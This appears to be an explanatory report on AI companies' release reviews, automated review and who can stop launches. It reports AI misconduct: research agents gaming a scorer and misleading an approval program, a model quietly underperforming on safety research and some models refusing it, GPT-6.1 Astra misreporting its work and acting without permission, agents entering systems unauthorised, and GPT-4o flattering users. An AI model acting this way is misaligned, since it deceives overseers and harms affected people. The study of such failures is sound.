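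OpenAI, for example, first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations and continued to test its safeguards during that period. After the limited release, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. Ten weeks later, Astra refused 83%, though it also refused slightly more harmless requests. But SecureBio used a prepared set of questions, so it could have run the same test before the release.

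Gradual release works best for harms that are common, visible and reversible. If a model fails dangerously once in every million conversations, a preview with 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Trusted organisations are also unlikely to attempt the attacks that worry a frontier safety team most. And once someone has used a model to make a weapon, the company can't undo the harm by withdrawing the model.

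The stages must also last long enough for staff to learn from them. In a few days, staff could spot an outage or a wave of complaints, but it would be much harder to detect a slow effect, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on the model.

### Telling efficient review from shallow review

A team can finish a review in a week by being efficient or by being careless, so the length of the review doesn't show which it was. The dates of the findings would help. If testers find most of the serious problems in the first few days and almost nothing in the last few, a longer test of the same kind would probably add little. If they are still finding serious problems on the final afternoon, they stopped too early.

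A company could check whether its short reviews miss serious problems by giving a second team the same version of a model for another month after release. The second team should include people who design new tests, since repeating the old ones would mostly reproduce the old results. By doing this for a few models a year, the company could learn how many serious problems its short reviews miss and which kinds of test need more time.

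Outside evaluators could report their start and end dates, the version they tested, and the tests they planned but did not finish. AISI and Apollo supplied some of this information for Astra. The company would then need to report which problems it fixed before release and whether anyone retested the fixes on the final version.

A company can judge how much time its product reviews need by comparing hours spent with later incidents, within the same category of risk. If Microsoft halved its review time for simple chatbots and the rate of serious incidents stayed the same over the next year, the hours it cut would probably have been unnecessary. Rare disasters need different evidence, because a company will usually go a year without one even if its reviews are poor. It could instead plant known faults in a few test products and count how many its reviewers catch in the time they normally get.

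## Handing review to software and AI

A company that can't give its reviewers more time can let software do part of their work. Meta uses questionnaires and automated rules to clear many product changes immediately. Google and Microsoft run automated attacks on their own AI systems, and testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Anthropic has tried agents that invent and test ways to make a model safer.

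### Meta's instant decisions

For years, staff at Meta judged whether a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp might expose private data, harm children or spread violent or false content. These reviewers had to approve an update before it could reach billions of users. In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, revealed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these privacy and integrity reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

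Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", a list, produced with AI, of the project's risks and the requirements it must meet. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met the requirements. Staff review a project by hand if the product team wants more advice or decides that the project involves a new kind of risk.

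Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. An unnamed former executive expected more harm to reach users before anyone noticed it. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She said a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, as long as people check it.

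Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" (*Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). He said that people write rules in advance, such as those for deleting data, that software applies them, and that anything the rules don't cover goes to a person.

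Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so he and NPR disagree mainly about what counts as a decision. Software can reliably apply a rule, such as one requiring a product to delete location data after 90 days, but it first has to work out from the team's answers that the rule applies and that nothing else is wrong. A team that hasn't noticed a risk to children won't mention it, and Microsoft's opening questions have the same weakness.

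The "low-risk" category is also broader than it may sound. The documents NPR saw showed Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman named AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process. A small change to a teenager's account settings may well be low-risk, but a person or a system still has to identify the changes that aren't.

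In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team as it moved reviews to AI, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and staff would still review high or novel risks. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the program, told employees that the automated process had made compliance more accurate.

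By March 2026 Meta had widened its privacy review into a company-wide Risk Review program. It handles tens of thousands of reviews a year, according to Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*. AI fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check it for accuracy. Protti wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

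He says the program finds risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently. Both claims are plausible, but he gives no error rates and doesn't say how closely the experts check a typical case. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), published in June, reports a separate plan with a similar number. That plan concerns people who review users' posts, not those who review new features.

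### When output doubles

Better evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that automated much of its code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set engineers a target of using AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

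Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more people writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled. Human and automated review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

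By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This is close to what the earlier workload example predicts when submissions double and deadlines don't change.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure leaves out many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. A privacy flaw could remain in a product for months without anyone reversing the change that caused it. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not reflect the loss of human review.

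The study covered one company with generous AI budgets, and code review is narrower than risk review. Still, the study shows how AI can add to reviewers' work while replacing some of their checks.

### Automated attacks and AI graders

Google's automated red teaming of the agent in its Chrome browser starts with security researchers, who write a varied set of attacks. Language models then produce more, and the system prioritizes attacks that would work widely or do a lot of damage. Google's human red teamers continue to search for unexpected failures without a fixed script. The company is also introducing "Buddy Agents", which watch another agent during a test, log what it does and assess whether it follows the rules.

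Microsoft has released ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a written policy for an agent into repeatable tests. The company's RAMPART evaluations regularly check whether a system still meets specific safety and security claims. Such tests are particularly useful for agents because a team can rerun them whenever it changes a tool or a permission, but they can't reveal a harm that the policy's writers never considered.

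When an automated attack succeeds, staff can repeat it, and they still decide how serious the flaw is and whether to fix it before release. A thousand failed attacks may amount to only a few real tests if a model generated them all from the same few examples.

Testers also need to know which of a model's answers are harmful, but there may be too many answers for people to read. An AI grader can sort them, though Microsoft researchers have found significant flaws in this method. People write the grading instructions and can check a sample of the grades.

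Using several AI graders helps less than it might seem. If three graders each miss 20% of harmful answers independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. If the graders tend to miss the same ones, that figure could be as high as 20%.

A study of scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers share many opinions with each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. The AI reviewers also made useful points that the people had missed, and 81.8% of these were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks worthwhile, but replacing the whole panel would lose about half of its specific criticisms.

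### Agents as safety researchers

Agents can already do some safety research well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tested them. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

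The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, a measure that penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

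For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so they depended on people to choose and check a varied set of tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

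The contest favoured the agents because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing results and couldn't try again. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. But starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results, which suggests they didn't need much guidance once people had defined the problem.

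A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, while others disguised training data that copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

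In a test closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours the trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the same ten failures.

### Choosing what to research

Many safety questions have no benchmark. Someone deciding how to detect deception in future models, for example, has to judge which of several research plans is most promising, possibly years before anyone knows the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of judgment.

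Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimated that another researcher would agree on which proposal was better 77% of the time.

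The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%), compared with about 46 expected from guessing. Almost all the models scored close enough to guessing that luck could explain the difference, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of around ten percentage points, so the test is a poor way to rank them.

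The human figure is uncertain too. It combines scores from different people, and a more usual method gave 83% on the 50 pairs where it could be used. Before the researchers talked to one another, their agreement was much lower, an estimated 53%. A company that replaces one hurried expert with an AI model may therefore lose less than the reported gap suggests, but it would also lose the discussion that made the experts' judgments more consistent.

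*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness in other fields. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which AI agents based on papers published up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers would take than at choosing concrete approaches within them. The comparison measures how closely the proposals resembled human choices, which may be poor, so it doesn't prove that the agents' proposals were worse.

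### What people still have to take on trust

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. If nobody can easily check a piece of safety research, a company might believe it has made its next model safe when it hasn't. This could happen even if the agents were honest and doing their best.

AI models may not always do their best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. An earlier test by the UK's AI Security Institute was more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four models. Two Claude models often refused to help, but researchers can at least see from a refusal that the work still needs doing.

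The evidence best supports automation where people can check the result against a standard they set beforehand, for example when an attack can be repeated or several good benchmarks measure the same failure. Companies rely much more on trust when they let AI decide that a product needs no human review, treat a lack of successful attacks as proof of safety, or let a model choose the direction of research.

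Meta could test part of its review system by publishing how often its auditors overturn an instant decision. Suppose it automates 27,000 reviews a year and wrongly clears 1% of them, or 270. A careful audit of 500 random cases would find about five of these errors, enough to reveal the problem. But if a very dangerous mistake occurs once in 5,000 cases, Meta would make about five a year, and the same audit would have a 90% chance of finding none. To catch those mistakes, its auditors would also need to select the cases most likely to involve serious harm, including some that the software has marked as low-risk.

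## Who can delay or stop a release

A review changes a product only if somebody acts on it. At most large AI companies, executives make the final decision on a release, and they usually have a launch date to meet. Safety staff can influence that decision in several ways, most of them weak.

### Forms of authority

A reviewer who holds a veto can stop a release, but the product launches if the reviewer is too overworked or undecided to use the veto. Where a company requires approval, the product waits until a reviewer says yes.

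Requiring approval does not work if people can bypass it. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's newest models. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without that approval, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025).

Executives can overrule advice, but how comfortable they are doing so depends partly on whether reviewers object in writing and the executive has to answer in writing. A court or a journalist may read that exchange years later, while an objection raised in a meeting may leave no record.

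Staff who lose an argument may also be able to appeal to the board of directors. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board's strongest power is to replace the chief executive, which is hard to use over a single product. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 for reasons that went well beyond any one release. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

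### Who decides at five companies

Earlier sections introduced the documents in which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe their arrangements. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, makes one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for ensuring that the company follows it. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each one.

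| Company | Document | Who makes the final decision | Can safety staff block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can delay a major release | No. The Safety Advisory Group recommends |
| Google | Progress report, February 2026 | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models; other forums for applications | Unclear. The report does not give the forum's members or voting rules |
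| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates, for models with high-risk capabilities | No for those models. Its rules restrict some uses in advance |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Senior decision-makers | No for severe risks. An ordinary feature must meet its listed requirements before launch |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, May 2025 (since revised) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | Only the Responsible Scaling Officer |

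Anthropic comes closest to giving a safety official a veto, because its policy requires the official and one other person to agree to a release. But when that version of the policy came out, the official was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he had his own stake in the models he was judging. Lower-ranking staff could anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy but could not stop a release.

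Safety staff have some narrower powers. OpenAI's on-call staff can pause training after a serious alert. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI defines a list of "restricted uses", which limit what the company may develop or release, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The office updates the list from time to time. It avoids arguments with teams that have already spent months on a product by writing the restriction before anyone has built it.

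Microsoft's product teams generally do their own manual red teaming for products the company does not class as high-risk, and the company checks the results in a "launch readiness assessment". A central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, handles high-risk systems. Employees can also raise concerns through an anonymous channel. These arrangements help an objection reach someone senior, but that person still has to decide what to do about it.

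Some companies have also reserved the right to lower their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that include announcing the change publicly. The clause drew criticism when Fortune (2025) reported on it. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its earlier promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, and its leaders argued that pausing would achieve little while others carried on. A safety team that relies on such a promise can therefore be overruled because of another company's actions.

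*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that new legislation increasingly treats developers' frontier safety frameworks as a way to hold them to account.

### Concerns that did not prevail

#### Google's Bard

Google released Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, on 21 March 2023. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Alba and Love, 2023), Bloomberg's report on the lead-up to the release, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

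Google had asked its staff to try its chatbot, Bard. One tester found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably result in serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the message.

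That April, the New York Times reported that two reviewers had also recommended blocking Bard's release in the formal review, and that their director, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the review. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

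Gennai told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. The two accounts differ on how fairly she treated the reviewers' work, but in both the reviewers had no power to stop Bard. By Gennai's account, they were also not meant to give an opinion on the most important question.

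At the time, Google scored products in several categories before release. Gennai had told her team in December 2022 that child safety still needed a perfect score but that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. In May 2023 Google opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories. It had labelled Bard an experiment, which made errors easier to excuse but would not have reduced the harm to a diver who followed bad advice.

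#### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to improve the model's personality. Users soon noticed that it praised foolish ideas. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

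OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, but some expert testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those results looked good too. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it could not turn the testers' impression into a score.

OpenAI chose to go ahead with the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Its A/B test was unlikely to catch the flattery, since people tend to enjoy it. OpenAI had made the problem worse by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Both the training and the test relied on users' approval, and the testers were the only people in the process who could have noticed this flaw.

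OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. It also changed its release process, saying that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a launch even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B results looked good. This gave testers' unease more weight, though OpenAI's managers would still decide when it was enough to block a launch.

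#### Meta's chatbot rules

Reviewers at Meta had approved the chatbot rules that later caused a scandal. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Horwitz, 2025), published by Reuters that August, described an internal document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. The document allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

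According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The document also said that the permitted answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The rules separated tolerable answers from forbidden ones, but few people outside the company could defend where they set the limit.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company deleted the passages on romantic conversations with children, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned. A US senator opened an investigation the day after publication. Two weeks later Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and to avoid discussing self-harm and eating disorders with them.

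In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that staff in several departments had raised concerns about sexual role-play and young users, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed for fewer restrictions to make the chatbots more engaging. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the Journal was right, the people who approved the rules knew that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions.

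A stronger veto would not have helped here, because the people who might have used it had already given their approval. If a rule is bad, someone who tests a chatbot against it will also report that the chatbot passed.

### Releases that companies held back

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of safety tests stopping a finished model came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

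The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Jain linked this second problem to the model's persistence, since a model that keeps trying to finish a task is more likely to ignore limits.

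Neither failing belongs to the three areas in which OpenAI's 2025 framework sets capability thresholds. The comparison with the previous model seems to have served as the threshold instead. Comparisons like this are easy for executives to grasp because they only have to decide whether to give customers a more deceptive model than the one they had in September, rather than how much deception is acceptable in general. But if each model only has to match the last one, a problem that was there from the start may never stop a release.

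The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. The Journal's description fits later events better, since the next model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The release dates only partly support this, since they show a delay against OpenAI's plans but little sign of a slowdown from its earlier pace. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra two to three months later, about the same gap as between the company's flagship releases earlier in the year. But if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned, customers would have had a new model within about a month or two.

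#### The training pauses

A company can also hold back a model during development. When OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities on 7 August 2026, it also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies during development, so in this case a written threshold did slow the work.

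Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in TIME that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's statement confirms the two-week pause and the hold on its largest run. Both concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. During the hold, OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved. OpenAI calls the largest run "planned", so it may never have started, and reports that OpenAI had paused "a large training run" are slightly inaccurate.

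According to the same statement, right after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also halted any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could resume, and moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Much other work was still paused on 18 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

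The delay to customers was short, since Astra still came out in early September. Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, it will have a checkpoint during training, where safety staff now have little formal say.

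That August, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards.

#### Open weights and staged access

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's planned open-weight model, one whose weights anyone could download, about a week before it was due. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes his explanation that the company needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". OpenAI had already delayed the model once that summer.

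He also pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. That makes the case for waiting much stronger than it is for a chatbot, where OpenAI can reverse a change, as it did within days with its flattering GPT-4o update. Before the release on 5 August, staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold.

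Pressure to delay a release sometimes comes from outside the company. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's limited release that month therefore can't be attributed to its own reviewers alone.

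#### Facial recognition at Microsoft

Microsoft's best-documented refusals concern software that identifies or analyses faces. A Californian law enforcement agency wanted to install it in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of everyone they stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in April 2019 that the company refused because the system had learned mostly from pictures of white men, so it would have made more mistakes with women and minorities, and officers would have held more of them for questioning. Smith said Microsoft had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country with a poor human rights record. It did supply the technology to an American prison because it thought the setting was limited enough.

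In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew a feature it was already selling in its Azure Face service, which could guess a person's emotional state, gender and age from a picture. Natasha Crampton, who heads the company's responsible-AI work, explained the decision in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022) by citing two problems that more testing could not have solved: scientists do not agree on what emotions are, and the link between a facial expression and a feeling varies between people and places.

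Microsoft closed these features to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year to stop using them. Anyone who wanted to identify people by their faces now had to apply to Microsoft and describe the intended use. The company kept some of the withdrawn features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. These controls let it refuse a harmful use without abandoning the technology, which it could not do with a model that anyone could download.

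### What separates the two groups

Nobody can say for certain what makes a company listen to its safety team, because there are so few cases and most have several possible causes. Comparing decisions by the same company is most useful, because more of the circumstances stay the same.

Google engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built a chatbot around 2020 and repeatedly asked to release it. Executives refused, at least once because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023. That same month, Google launched Bard over its reviewers' objections. The technology had improved and Google had added disclaimers, but the largest change was that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made waiting look riskier for Google's business. Google's reviewers may have had no more influence in 2020 than in 2023, because their caution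 in 2020 matched what executives were already inclined to do.

In April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a release despite testers' concerns about the model's behaviour. Those concerns rested only on an impression, while the model's measured results were good. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model after researchers showed that it had become more deceptive than the one already on sale. Between the two decisions, the company had publicly promised that bad behaviour could block a launch. That promise and the researchers' measurements probably both contributed to the second decision, though OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny by then, after what Zeff called a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue.

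A measurable result isn't always enough to delay or stop a release. Bard's testers had concrete examples of dangerous advice, and anyone at Google could have counted how often it occurred. Written standards aren't always enough either, since Meta had hundreds of pages of them, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a written threshold isn't always necessary. Thresholds seem to help most when staff agree on them before they know which product will fail. Executives who want to go ahead then have to argue against their own company's rule, which is harder than arguing with a colleague.

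Executives decide on releases at nearly all these companies, so their backing in every case where a company held something back explains little. Who brings them the objection matters more. As the head of safety systems, Jain could defend the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in newspaper interviews, while the reviewers of Bard had to go through a director who disagreed with them.

Commercial cost is the explanation that best fits these cases. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor was 25 days old, and the company's president had called that model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). OpenAI could skip a version without losing much commercially. Microsoft gave up a minor feature of one cloud service. Google, by contrast, feared for its search business when it launched Bard. The main exception is the August training pause, which OpenAI went through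 with even though, by its own account, it was costly. The pause came after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and a repeat could have been even more expensive.

Public attention mostly had an effect only after companies had acted. It made OpenAI withdraw an update and Meta delete a rule within days, although both had passed internal review. A company that expects such attention may be more careful next time, but it may also become more guarded about what its staff put in writing.

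### The cases nobody hears about

Each of these decisions became public for a specific reason. Employees talked to reporters about Bard, and someone gave Meta's rules to Reuters. OpenAI explained its GPT-4o update because millions of people had already seen it fail. Altman had announced a release date for the open-weight model, so he had to explain why he missed it.

Most delays have no such trigger. If a team finds a problem in March and the launch moves from April to May, outsiders who didn't know about the April date see an ordinary release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's slowdown as possibly the first *public* example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

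Suppose safety staff object to 100 launches in a year. Managers quietly fix or postpone 70 of them and overrule the objection to the other 30, and two of those 30 go wrong badly enough to make the news. The public hears about the two overruled objections but not the 70 that managers acted on. It also doesn't hear about the 28 products that were released over an objection without visible harm, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of those.

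For the most advanced models, the distortion can go in the opposite direction. A company gains credit for announcing that it held something back, especially when it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was in August 2026. It has no such incentive to disclose that its chief executive rejected the safety group's advice. In November 2025, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board committee that can delay a release, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

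## Where the teams sit, and what closures and moves change

The two Google reviewers who wanted to block Bard worked for Jen Gennai. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, her Responsible Innovation team belonged to the global affairs division rather than to the groups that built AI. A team's position in the company affects how early it can try a new model. It also determines who sets the team's budget, who decides its members' pay and promotion, and which executive has to defend the team when it causes trouble.

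### Four places for a team

A central office serves the whole company, as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI does. Sony set one up at its corporate headquarters in 2021. VentureBeat reported that year that Sony's product teams had to submit information about the AI products they were building, which the office then assessed. Alice Xiang, who led Sony's work on AI ethics, said the process starts before anyone writes code. A central office can hold every product to the same standard, but its staff know little about a product beyond what the product team tells them.

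An embedded specialist works inside a product or research team and hears about design changes when the engineers do. But her manager is often also responsible for launching the product, so her objection could make him or her miss a deadline. The business software company Salesforce moved towards this arrangement in 2021 by transferring its ethics office from its Office of Equality to its product organisation. Kathy Baxter, who led an ethics team there, said her colleagues discuss with product teams whether something should exist at all.

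A safety unit within a research division can get access to unfinished models and the computing power to study them. Its members can usually also publish if their managers allow it, but those managers may also be responsible for making the next model more capable.

A team in policy or legal affairs works with colleagues who understand regulation and rarely have launch dates to meet. But it has to ask another division for models and technical help. Some of its colleagues must also present the company favourably to governments, and a damaging test result would make that harder.

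| Place | Example | Access to unreleased models | Likely source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI | Depends on what product teams must submit | Senior executives |
| Embedded in product teams | Microsoft's "champions" | Early and informal | A manager with a launch date |
| Research division | OpenAI's safety teams since July 2026 | Early, including unfinished versions | Leaders who are also building the next model |
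| Policy or legal affairs | Google's Responsible Innovation team, until 2024 | By arrangement with the developers | Colleagues who defend the company in public |

A determined executive can offset most of these tendencies. For example, a policy unit with a guaranteed right to test every model could have better access than a research unit that has to ask each time.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team, told VentureBeat that it was useful to have some ethics researchers close to product teams and others at a distance. Gebru wanted some researchers to be free to criticise their employer, and gave Microsoft Research as a good example of a group that people see as separate from the rest of the company. She also wanted specialists inside the product organisations, because a company can point to an independent team as proof of its ethics and then ignore what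 the team finds. But she doubted that any researchers could be fully independent of the company that employed them.

### Closures before 2026

Gebru and Mitchell's team was in Google's research division, which did not protect either of them. In December 2020 Gebru clashed with Google over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said the company fired her by email, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The following February, Fortune (2021) reported that Google had put the team under a new vice president, Marian Croak, in place of the manager who had dismissed Gebru. Google fired Mitchell a day later and said she had moved confidential documents out of the company.

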